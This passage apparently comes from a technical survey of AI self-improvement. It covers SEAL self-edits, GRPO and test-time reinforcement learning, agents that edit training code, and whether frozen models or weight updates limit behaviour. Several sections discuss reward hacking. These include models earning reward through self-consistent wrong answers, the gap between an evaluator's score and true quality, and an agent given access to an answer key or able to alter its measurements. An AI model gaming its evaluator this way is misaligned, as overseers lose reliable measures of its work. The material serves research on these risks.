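In STaR, people decide how training uses the model's answers. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduces SEAL, a method that lets the model make part of that decision. The model writes a "self-edit", which is either new training text or a list of settings for its own training run. An inner loop fine-tunes the model using the self-edit and tests the result. An outer loop trains the model to write self-edits that lead to better test results.

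In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to learn short passages well enough to answer questions about them later without seeing them. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five different lists of implications. The program trained a LoRA adapter on each list three times, with different random seeds, and tested the adapted model on questions about the passage. The program then picked the best list for each passage and fine-tuned the model to write more lists like those 50. One round took 750 small training runs, or about six hours on two H100 processors. The researchers ran two rounds and then tested the model on new passages, training on them either one at a time or 200 in a single run.

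| What the model trained on | Correct, one passage | Correct, 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and its own implications, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and its own implications, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

With one passage, SEAL scores less than a point higher than training on data from the much larger GPT-4.1. It scores 7.3 points higher than the same model before the outer loop, but changing the prompt produced a larger gain. When the researchers asked the model to rewrite the passage in several ways instead of listing implications, it reached 49.4% without the outer loop. Two rounds of the outer loop then raised this to 55.6%. Here, changing one sentence in the scaffold raised the score more than the weight update did, and much of the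 gain from the weight update remained when the two were combined.

A second experiment used ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, and a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. Each self-edit specified whether to use each of four methods for generating extra examples, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, and which tokens to count in the error. After training in the outer loop, 72.5% of the model's self-edits led to a correct solution, compared with 20% before. The test covered only eight puzzles, with five self-edits each, so 72.5% means 29 out of 40. The researchers had also selected puzzles that this model could solve after suitable training, and it solved all of them with settings designed by people.

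The value of a self-edit depends on the model's current weights. A list of implications that helps today's model might do little for it after ten more updates, so Zweiger and colleagues test every self-edit on the current weights and don't reuse old scores. Results from early rounds may therefore be poor predictors of later ones.

SEAL also causes mild catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what a model learned before. In one test, the model updated itself after each passage in a series, and the researchers repeatedly re-tested it on the earlier passages. Its accuracy on those gradually declined as the updates accumulated, though it never collapsed completely. SEAL's reward counts only the current passage, so nothing in the training loop discourages forgetting. Zweiger and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for it to the reward.

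### Reinforcement learning from automatic scores

STaR's filter amounts to a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and Zelikman and colleagues show that the method approximates reinforcement learning. STaR learns only from successes, while Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, also learns from failures. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 later used the same kind of training at larger scale.

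The model first produces a group of rollouts for the same question, and an evaluator gives each rollout i a reward rᵢ. The training program then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The result Aᵢ is the rollout's advantage, and std(r) is the standard deviation, which measures how much the group's rewards differ. Suppose a group of eight rollouts has one success, with reward 1, and seven failures, with reward 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.3307. The success has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.3307 ≈ +2.65, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.125) / 0.3307 ≈ −0.38. The eight advantages add up to zero.

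| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

These figures use the standard deviation defined in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the number of rollouts. Some programs divide by one less, which changes the first pair to +2.47 and −0.35. *OR Else* lists this convention, the size of the group and the variety of its rewards among the things that affect the method.

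In GRPO, each rollout with the rarer outcome in its group has a stronger effect on the update, and a group whose rollouts all receive the same reward provides no learning signal. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) points out that most rollouts fail on hard questions, so the group offers little guidance where the model most needs it. Larger groups help because they are more likely to contain a success. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often uses far more rollouts per question than other methods.

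Training then raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in the others. In the basic version, every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so if a successful solution contains a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour too. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each reasoning step separately.

Two brakes keep the model from changing too fast. Let w be a token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the rollout. The token contributes

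min(w·A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

to the objective, where clip replaces any w outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With ε = 0.2, for example, a token in a successful rollout earns nothing more once it has become 1.2 times as probable. The other brake is a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model.

Neither clipping nor the penalty limits how far a long training run can change the model. Clipping applies separately to each batch of rollouts, and a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. In the iterative version of the algorithm, the current model also becomes the new reference at the start of each iteration, so the penalty applies only to changes made since then.

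*DeepSeekMath* used GRPO to train a model with 7 billion weights on about 144,000 maths questions, with 64 rollouts per question. The trained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K and 51.7% on MATH, a harder set. It also improved on every other maths benchmark tested, including Chinese ones, although all its training questions were related to GSM8K and MATH. But when Zweiger and colleagues tried GRPO for SEAL's outer loop, they found the training unstable and went back to fine-tuning on the best attempts, much as STaR does.

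### Treating the majority answer as the right one

All of these methods need correct answers from somewhere, if only to build the evaluator. Test-time reinforcement learning, introduced in *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), trains a model on a test's questions without using the answer key. The model writes 64 answers to each question. The program takes the most common answer as the label and gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it and 0 to the rest. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the 64 answers.

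With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a hard maths competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. But the same model fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on graduate-level science questions, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME. Training on one benchmark also raised scores on others, so the models weren't just settling on answers to particular questions. In one run, the trained model's average accuracy ended up more than 20 points above that of the original model's majority vote, which had supplied the first labels. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the votes improving as the model does.

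Part of the gain may come from a model learning to finish its answers rather than getting better at maths. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, its accuracy on the easiest level rose from 25.9% to 71.2%. Before training, though, it had scored lower on the easiest level than on the middle one (36.3%). Its answers to the easy problems averaged 2,339 tokens before training, with a limit of 3,072, and 624 afterwards, so it had probably been rambling. On the hardest level, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%, and Zuo and colleagues conclude that the method fails when a model knows too little about the task to begin with.

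Surprisingly, the method works on AIME even though the majority answer was right for only 37% of the questions at the start. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the rewards were still correct. They call it a "lucky hit" when a wrong label gives an answer the correct reward. Suppose the right answer is 12 and eight rollouts answer 9, 9, 12, 4, 7, 15, 20 and 31. The label is 9, which is wrong, but 4, 7, 15, 20 and 31 all get a reward of 0, as they would have with the right label, so five of the eight rewards are correct.

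The 92% figure overstates the quality of the signal. In this example, both answers of 9 get an advantage of +1.73, while the correct answer, 12, gets −0.58, as do the other answers that don't match the label. Whenever the label is wrong, every answer that training reinforces is wrong too. The lucky hits limit the damage, but useful positive signal can come only from questions where the majority is right.

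Later papers focus on this weakness. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can be rewarded and so gain a larger share of the vote each round, and it proposes checking answers with a tool before counting them. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as right only if agreement is strong, and otherwise tries to rule out bad answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that voting discards all information about the minority answers, which on hard problems may include the correct one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that there is no formal account yet of when the labels are reliable.

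Zuo and colleagues argue that taking the reward from the model's own votes mitigates reward hacking. This does remove an outside judge that the model could learn to exploit, but a model that gives the same answer every time earns the full reward whether or not the answer is right. Once all the rollouts for a question agree, every advantage is zero, so further training on that question can't correct a wrong answer. Each update to the weights also changes the evaluator, so the end point is harder to forecast than in the scaffold loops, where people fixed the evaluator before the run.

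### An AI that edits the training program

A training program contains many choices that an AI could revise, such as the data, the learning rate and the loss function, which is the formula for the error that training reduces. *Discovering preference optimization algorithms with and for large language models* (2024), which *TrainExplorer* (2026) cites, describes an early attempt to revise the loss function this way. As the title indicates, language models helped find algorithms for training language models on preferences, which are judgements about which of two answers is better.

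The best-known example from industry made training faster. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), describes a coding agent of that name that uses Gemini models to propose programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best ones, much like the evolutionary loops in the previous section. One of its targets was a kernel, a low-level routine that runs constantly during training and multiplies large matrices by splitting them into smaller pieces. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split them, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, it slightly sped up the training of its own successors.

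These figures come from Google, as does the claim that such work used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. Google Cloud, which offers AlphaEvolve to customers, also says that the payments company Klarna used it to double its training speed.

A faster kernel is an unusually predictable kind of self-improvement. It should compute the same products as the old one, apart from rounding, and engineers can compare the two directly. The training run then costs less but should produce much the same model. A new loss function, by contrast, changes what the model learns. AlphaEvolve has made edits of this kind too, though the announcement reports none to a language model. While searching for faster ways to multiply matrices, it rewrote a training procedure's optimizer, starting weights and loss function in a sequence of 15 changes.

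By 2026, many groups were building agents that edit training code, run it, read the result and try again. *EvoTrainer* (2026) cites Andrej Karpathy's AutoResearch as a demonstration of this loop on the pretraining of small GPT models. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) treats each code edit as an action and uses the error on unseen text as the reward. Its system stops unpromising runs early. The paper claims that the system beats human experts on a benchmark that fits on one processor, and it claims to prove that the loop converges to the lowest error it can reach. Even if the proof is sound, it covers only that error and doesn't predict how else the trained model might behave.

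An edit to a training recipe can improve one measure and still be unacceptable. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) gives the examples of a change that improves quality but makes the model too large, and one that saves time but misses the required accuracy. An outside evaluator controls the measurements, so the agents can't alter them, and every trial leaves a record of the proposal, the code and the result, including crashes. The agents improved all three starting recipes without human intervention during the search.

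*Athanor* (2026) sets a broader task. An agent is given a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, and must improve six of its abilities at once. The agent writes its own data and training programs, without a stronger model to copy from, while a separate environment runs the jobs and measures the results. The final score comes from questions the agent never sees, which guards against training on the test. Covering six abilities also makes it harder for the agent to improve one at the expense of another.

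Every trial in such a loop requires a training run, which takes far more compute than the few rollouts needed to test a new prompt. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) tries to reduce this compute by training its research agent largely on a second model's predictions of how experiments would turn out.

Less is public about work inside the large laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This figure, also self-reported, covers all kinds of code, so it doesn't show how much of the training procedure AI has changed or whether those changes improved the resulting models.

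### What a weight update does that a scaffold edit does not

GEPA improved the returns prompt in the earlier example by adding a couple of sentences about delivery dates. A GRPO run on a model of similar ability might achieve the same improvement by changing billions of weights, most of them by minute amounts, and no single change would correspond to the rule about delivery dates. *DeepSeekMath* used a learning rate of one millionth.

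A weight update also applies to every answer the updated model gives, to any user, on any question. By contrast, the message that Self-Harness added for Qwen3.5 has no effect until a tool call fails, and it doesn't affect customers who use the same model through different software.

An experiment in *DeepSeekMath* shows how large the effect on other skills can be. The researchers trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 400 billion tokens of code, and its score on HumanEval, a programming test, reached 25.0%. They then trained it on 150 billion tokens of maths. Its score on a broad knowledge test rose from 25.0% to 36.2%, but its HumanEval score fell to 12.2%, the same as before the code training. Its score on MBPP, another programming test, fell from 40.0% to 17.0%. The code training still had some lasting effect, since the model ended up better at maths than one first trained on general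 text.

People planned that experiment, and it used far more data than most self-improvement loops do. The damage was also avoidable, since the model scored 29.3% on HumanEval and 39.4% on MBPP when the researchers mixed the code and maths in a single stage. But mixing in old material protects only the skills someone thought to include, and a loop that measured only maths would have recorded the original run as a success.

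An operator can undo a weight update by restoring a saved copy of the model, which takes little storage. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 14 gigabytes. STaR keeps its original model because every round starts from it. Without a copy, the operator has to repeat the training from some earlier point or try to train away the unwanted behaviour, and the extra training may cause new damage.

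Saved copies of the weights help less when the harmful update is not the latest one. Suppose a SEAL model has made eight updates and the third turns out to be harmful. The operator can restore the weights from before the third update, but that also removes the five later updates. Rerunning those five won't reproduce them exactly, because a model without the third update will write different self-edits.

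### Readable code, unreadable weights

AlphaEvolve wrote a short rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. Google DeepMind lists the advantages of such human-readable code as interpretability, ease of debugging, predictability and ease of deployment. An engineer can read the rule to see how it assigns jobs. An engineer can't learn as much about a trained model by reading its training code, because the model answers users with its weights, and those depend on the data, the random seed and millions of small training steps as well as on the code.

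An engineer can therefore understand an edit to a training program completely and still not know what the model will do. SEAL's ARC experiment is a very simple example. Each self-edit has seven entries, all in plain terms, yet before the outer loop ran, only one in five self-edits led to a correct solution. The only way to find out which ones worked was to train the model with them.

GRPO's formula has a similar problem. It divides each rollout's contribution by its length in tokens, which keeps long answers from counting more than short ones but also weakens the penalty on each token of a long failure. Suppose two failed rollouts from the group of eight each have an advantage of −0.38. Each token gets a push of −0.0038 in a rollout of 100 tokens, but only −0.00038 in one of 1,000 tokens. The model can therefore drift towards longer answers although nobody asked for them. *OR Else* reports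 that later work on a method called Dr. GRPO identified a bias in the objective that can favour longer responses and proposed a corrected formula.

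## Whether a frozen model limits what the system can do, in principle

Since the effects of a weight update are so hard to read, freezing the model looks like a way to set limits in advance. The argument runs as follows:

1. The model is frozen, so it assigns the same probabilities to the same input however the scaffold changes.
2. A scaffold only selects and combines what the model can already produce.
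3. What the model can already produce therefore limits the behaviour of the whole system.

The statement about the model holds unless a tool lets the scaffold retrain or replace the model. The statement about scaffolds is harder to assess because it depends on what "can already produce" means and leaves out what tools add.

### Every text has some probability

Taken literally, a language model can produce any text at all. In its last step, it computes a score z for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

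pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_V))

A language model computes each token's probability using an exponential, which is never zero, so every finite sequence of tokens has a positive probability. The exception is when software excludes some tokens before sampling, for example by discarding the least likely. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, concludes that possible versus impossible is usually the wrong distinction to make between outputs.

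A frozen model gives every sequence a positive probability, so the limit it sets doesn't rule out any harmful command. The same is true of a retrained model, so this limit can't be used to distinguish scaffold changes from weight changes.

Many of these probabilities are too small to matter. If a command has 20 tokens and the model assigns each a probability of one in a thousand, the whole command has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, so in practice the model will never produce it. A useful argument has to address what a scaffold can make likely.

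### Models built to obey any prompt

Several theorems suggest that a prompt can make any output likely. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that prompting is Turing-complete. They constructed a single transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that, with its weights fixed, can compute any function a computer can compute, given the right prompt.

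The construction resembles a processor running software. The prompt contains a program for an imaginary machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s, and each instruction moves along a tape, writes a digit, jumps to another instruction or halts. For example, five instructions are enough to flip a digit: if the cell holds a 1, jump to the fourth instruction; write 1; halt; write 0; halt. The transformer writes out every step as text and uses that text to reconstruct the state of the tapes.

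Qiu and colleagues note that without these written steps, a transformer can't even determine whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A scaffold that gives the model room to write can therefore extend what the model computes.

But Qiu and colleagues set the weights by hand for this purpose. Their network also does exact arithmetic, always picks the highest-scoring token, and draws information only from the best-matching earlier tokens. They don't claim that training on ordinary text produces such a network.

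Other theorems concern universal approximation, which means getting as close as desired to any function in some broad class. They use prefixes, which resemble soft prompts but add trained vectors at every layer instead of only at the input. According to *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024), one attention head, a small component of a transformer, can approximate any continuous function with the right prefix. The paper also calculates how long the prefix has to be for a given precision. For functions that turn one sequence into another, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) adds that the network's depth has to grow in proportion to the sequence's length.

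*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows that an untrained one-layer network with random weights can approximate a broad class of smooth functions, given a suitable soft prompt. The prompt makes the network imitate a classical statistical method that estimates a value by averaging known values at nearby points. The random weights contain no information about the target function, so the prompt has to supply all of it. More demanding targets require a longer prompt, larger numbers in it or a wider network.

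In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, an earlier paper from the same Oxford group, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) give an especially clear example by constructing a transformer that outputs any chosen sequence when given a single trained vector. The vector lists the sequence, with one number per token, and the network looks up the entries. They point out that anyone who already had a table of the right answers wouldn't need a learning algorithm.

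The theorems show that frozen weights need not limit behaviour. But each assumes that someone has chosen the weights or put the solution in the prompt, whereas an improvement loop has to work with the weights that training produced.

### What a prefix can't change

For an ordinary trained model, there is evidence on the other side. As a transformer processes a token, each attention head distributes weights over the tokens so far and blends information from them in those proportions. The weights add up to 100%. Petrov and colleagues showed that if a prefix takes a share a of the attention, every other token's weight shrinks by the same factor:

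new weight = old weight × (1 − a)

Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to the order date in a customer's email, 30% to the delivery date and 10% to the rest. If a prefix takes half of the attention, those figures become 30%, 15% and 5%. The order date still gets twice as much as the delivery date, and no prefix can reverse that within this layer, although training the weights can.

To see whether this matters in practice, Petrov and colleagues trained a tiny transformer, with one layer and one head, to sort ten digits in ascending order. It got 91% of test sequences completely right. They then tried to make it sort in descending order. It reached 85% when they trained all the weights, but 0% when they trained only a prefix. The original model attended to the smallest numbers first, and the prefix couldn't change that.

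Prefixes did much better when the model already had the skill. A second model had learned to sort in either order and to add one or two to every digit, but it was given no indication of which of the four tasks to do, so its accuracy on each was about 25%. With a prefix trained for one task, accuracy on that task rose to at least 90%. With a prefix, a deeper model with the same training also reached 93% accuracy on a new task, sorting the digits and then adding one. But when the new task was to replace each digit with the number of times it appeared, accuracy with a prefix was only 1%, even though a transformer with two layers of two heads each can solve that task exactly. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts and prefixes can bring out or combine skills from training but can't teach a completely new one.

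This conclusion is broader than the theorem, which does not rule out a prompt that gets a full-sized model to use the delivery date instead of the order date. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* acknowledges that a prefix in one layer can change the attention in the next, though in a more limited way than training can. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise restricts the fixed proportions to a single layer.

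*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly changed the attention patterns of large language models, and that longer prefixes changed them more. The models still performed badly, which led the researchers to doubt that fixed attention was the cause. The claim that a prompt can't teach a new skill rests mainly on small experiments, though there are proofs for some very small networks. For example, *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) gives a dataset that no soft prompt can make a certain one-layer transformer reproduce, because two of the dataset's examples share a token but need different outputs.

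### Two coins that no tested prompt could handle

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason why prompting may not work for some tasks. It treats a trained model as a predictor that starts with probabilities for which task it faces and updates them with every token. A prompt acts as extra evidence, and enough of it will identify the target if that is a single task from training. But evidence tends to concentrate probability on one task, which is a problem when the target is a mixture of tasks.

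They tested this on small networks trained to predict coin flips. Every training sequence came from a new coin, whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 100%. After h heads in n flips, the ideal predicted chance of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2). The new task used only two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%, and each sequence was equally likely to come from either.

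The formula shows why a prompt works poorly here. The table gives the chance of heads predicted by an ideal predictor that knows about the two coins, and by one with the original training, first without a prompt and then with a prompt of three heads and three tails.

| Flips so far | Knows about the two coins | Original training, no prompt | Original training, balanced prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
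| One head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Ten heads | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.78 |

Without a prompt, the predictor becomes too confident because it allows for coins that land heads more than 80% of the time. The balanced prompt limits this overconfidence after ten heads, but it also makes the prediction change far too little after the first one.

None of the four kinds of prompt that Genewein and colleagues tried, including soft prompts, made the networks perform ideally on this task. Lengthening the soft prompt from 6 vectors to 25 didn't help. Training all the weights did produce ideal performance, as did training a LoRA adapter on the transformer. A soft prompt was enough when the task was a single coin that landed heads 20% of the time.

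These were networks with one hidden or attention layer, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what counts as a new task for a frontier model. Their theory also doesn't cover soft prompts, because the vectors needn't resemble anything in the model's training data. In one experiment, a soft prompt made an untrained transformer's predictions close to ideal on the same two coins, but they soon got worse on sequences longer than those used to tune the prompt.

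### The limits of text

The loops that rewrite prompts mostly produce text, which is more restricted than vectors. Petrov and colleagues show this by counting. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, and each question and each answer is one token. There are 3³ = 27 ways to assign answers to the three questions but only three one-token prompts, so these prompts can't produce most of the assignments from a given model. Longer prompts allow more assignments, but the prompt length needed for an arbitrary table of answers grows with the table.

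*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves several further limits on text prompts. A prompt much shorter than the answer loses influence over the later parts of the answer. A prompt much longer than the answer can outweigh the question, so the model tends to give the same answer to all questions of the same length that end in the same token. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, at least in some transformers. But for certain sets of questions, no transformer can accurately produce every possible set of answers with prompts of a practical length.

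None of this contradicts the universality theorems, which use soft prompts or specially constructed transformers. Yu and colleagues prove that for any transformer, some lengths are too long, but they don't calculate those lengths for commercial models.

Their result about search may matter more for an improvement loop. Finding the best text prompt of a practical length is NP-hard even for a single question, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. A prompt that would produce some behaviour can therefore exist without any loop finding it. But the result concerns the worst case, and GEPA often found good prompts with a few thousand rollouts.

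### What tools and memory add

All of these limits concern a model that only receives a prompt. An agent also has tools, which return text that the model didn't write. In the earlier example about returns, the customer gave only the order date. No general instruction in the prompt could supply the lamp's delivery date, but a tool that looks up the courier's records could. Training the weights wouldn't help either if the lamp was delivered after training. A calculator or a Python interpreter adds computation, and a memory file keeps facts that the weights never contained.

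A new tool can also make the model's existing outputs dangerous. Once the scaffold can run commands, text that used to be harmless can delete files, even if the model is no more likely to write it than before. Wahi treats new tools and permissions as changes to the agent's environment, and recommends holding the environment fixed when comparing prompts with weight updates. A one-line edit that gives an agent access to a folder containing the answer key is therefore a change to its environment, not just a small change to the prompt.

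So in most agents, the scaffold does more than select and combine the model's outputs. The system still depends on the model to call the right tool and interpret the result. But scaffold changes and weight updates can each do things the other can't. A weight update could reverse the sorting order in that tiny transformer when a prefix could not, while a tool can supply facts that training could not have put into the weights.

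### From possible to reachable

It is more useful to ask what a particular kind of change can achieve within a stated budget, such as a number of rollouts or hours of training. Here, "reachable behaviour" means the behaviour that such a change can produce within that budget. Wahi makes a related distinction between the behaviours a method can represent and those an optimizer will find.

Researchers often measure how far a system has moved with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Let p(y) be the original probability of an output y, and q(y) its probability after the change. Then

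KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y))

where the sum runs over all outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it becomes large when the new system often produces things that used to be rare. If two answers were equally likely and one now has a 90% chance, the divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats.

For one very simple scaffold, there is a limit that anyone can calculate in advance. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from a frozen model and returns the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that

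KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000, this comes to about 5.9 nats. The true divergence can be far lower, although earlier papers treated the formula as exact. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, selection can at most return the better one every time, so the divergence stays below log 2, about 0.69 nats, however many samples the scaffold draws.

Suppose a model produces some behaviour with a probability of one in a million per sample, and the evaluator scores it above everything else. Best-of-n returns that behaviour whenever it appears among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

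| Samples per answer | Upper bound on KL, in nats | Chance of the rare behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 13.9 | 95% |

With 1,000 samples per answer, the rare behaviour remains rare. In general, best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample. The argument about frozen models needs this kind of guarantee, but it holds only if the scaffold does nothing except select.

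The 5.9-nat limit alone would guarantee much less. A different method that moved the system the same distance, but only toward this one behaviour, could raise the behaviour's probability from one in a million to about 48%.

A prompt can move the model's behaviour further still. Suppose a model answers in Latin once in a million times. Adding "Answer in Latin" to the prompt might make it do so almost always, a shift of about 13.8 nats. Those three words would move the model's behaviour further than drawing a thousand samples per answer. Wahi notes that a limit on prompt length leaves finitely many possible prompts but gives no useful bound on how far they move the model's behaviour.

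How a loop searches also affects what it can reach. A loop that relies on a one-in-a-million behaviour appearing by chance would have only a 0.7% chance of seeing it in 7,100 rollouts, the most that GEPA used on a benchmark with Qwen3 8B. But GEPA's reflecting model can write an instruction for something that has never appeared in a rollout. A behaviour's rarity is therefore much weaker protection against a model that can propose it directly.

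Weight updates can make selection cumulative. Suppose a loop trains the model to imitate the answers that best-of-1,000 returns, much as STaR trains on correct answers, and the imitation is perfect. After one round, the one-in-a-million behaviour has a probability of 0.1%. Selecting from 1,000 samples of the new model raises this to 63%, and a third round makes it practically certain. Each round has the same limit but starts from the model trained in the previous round.

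Choosing the best of many samples from a frozen model may, in principle, change behaviour as much as updating the weights, but it can take too many samples to be practical. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that best-of-n can do roughly the same as ideal reinforcement learning with a limit on KL divergence. For an output of m tokens and a limit of δ nats per token, this takes about e^(mδ) samples. If δ is 0.1, an output of 100 tokens needs about 22,000 samples, and an output of 1,000 tokens needs more than 10⁴³.

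Even where good limits exist for each part of a system, they may not combine into a limit for the whole. If a loop changes the prompt and then applies best-of-n, the formula of Beirami and colleagues measures the distance from the model with its new prompt, not from the original system. Wahi points out that KL divergences can't simply be added to get the total.

### Why a small distance can still do harm

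A limit on distance also doesn't limit damage. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's account by mistake once in a million requests, and a change to its prompt raises this to once in a thousand. If nothing else changes, the system has moved by only about 0.006 nats, but over a million requests it will delete about a thousand accounts instead of one.

Wahi examines whether limiting how far a system can move from its original version can contain reward hacking. The single-author paper is theoretical and includes no new experiments on language models. Wahi defines the gap as a system's average score from the evaluator minus the average quality of its work. The first proposition assumes that the gap is at most ε(d) for any system within a distance d of the original. A method that can move the system at most a distance D therefore can't produce a gap larger than ε(D).

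Applying the result requires knowing ε. Wahi also gives a version that requires less knowledge. If the evaluator's error on any single output lies within a range of width M, moving d nats changes the gap by at most M√(d/2). At 2 nats, this bound equals M, which is already the largest change possible. Under the best-of-n formula, d passes 2 nats at n = 20, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for best-of-1,000.

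Moving farther doesn't necessarily mean a larger gap. In one counterexample, a system has three equally likely outputs, all worthless, but the evaluator gives the second a score of 1 and the others 0, so the original system has a gap of 1/3. Wahi compares two methods, each of which can keep the original system or make one change.

| | Probabilities after the change | KL from the original | Gap after the change |
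|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| Method B | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

Method A moves the system about 20 times as far as Method B, but away from the output that the evaluator overrates, so the gap never exceeds its original 1/3. Method B makes a tiny change in the wrong direction and raises the gap to 0.40. The true quality is zero throughout, so the example shows a misleading score, not a system getting worse.

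In a larger calculation with five outputs, Wahi includes a case in which the system does get worse. One method, a rough stand-in for a small prompt budget, can shift probabilities in only one way and by a limited amount. It raises true quality from 0.31 to 0.60 when the evaluator overrates rare outputs, but lowers it to 0.04 when the evaluator overrates the most common output. Keeping the system close to where it started offers little protection if the evaluator overrates an output the system already favors.

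Wahi's second proposition covers cases where one method can produce every behaviour that another can, and more. The broader method's largest possible gap is then at least as large as the other's. This applies to weight updates and prompt edits only if training can reproduce everything the prompts in question can do, which is no longer true once a scaffold can add tools. Even where it applies, the proposition doesn't show that weight updates are riskier, because it concerns only the worst behaviour available, which a training run may never find and a prompt optimizer may find quickly.

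## What each level has gained in measured comparisons

In principle, changes to either the scaffold or the weights can greatly alter a system. Finding out how much each has altered real systems takes experiments, and few experiments change only one thing at a time.

### Early estimates

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared many techniques by their compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times as much training compute a developer would need to get the same improvement without the technique. If a model with a search tool matches a plain model trained with ten times the compute, the tool's gain is 10. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5, and some above 20. But Davidson and colleagues worked from published results instead of running new experiments, and their survey mixes the two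 levels, since some of the techniques require fine-tuning.

METR (formerly ARC Evals), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measured the effects of further training and better scaffolding separately in a 2024 experiment. It first put the same simple scaffold around successive versions of GPT-4 and gave them 195 tasks, such as building a small web server or repairing a faulty one. The raw pretrained model succeeded 5% of the time, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, succeeded 30% of the time, a gain of 26 points before rounding. METR then kept that version and improved the scaffold with better prompts, more tools and a step that picks the best of eight possible actions. This raised the success rate to 38%, an 8-point gain that was not statistically significant.

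Even those 8 points don't come purely from the scaffold, because the program that picked the best action was a fine-tuned copy of the same model. The 26 points may be too high, since METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it well for such tasks. Results from 2026 look very different on at least one benchmark.

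### One model, two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games on a coloured grid whose rules and goals the player has to discover. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number people need, so it measures efficiency as well as success.

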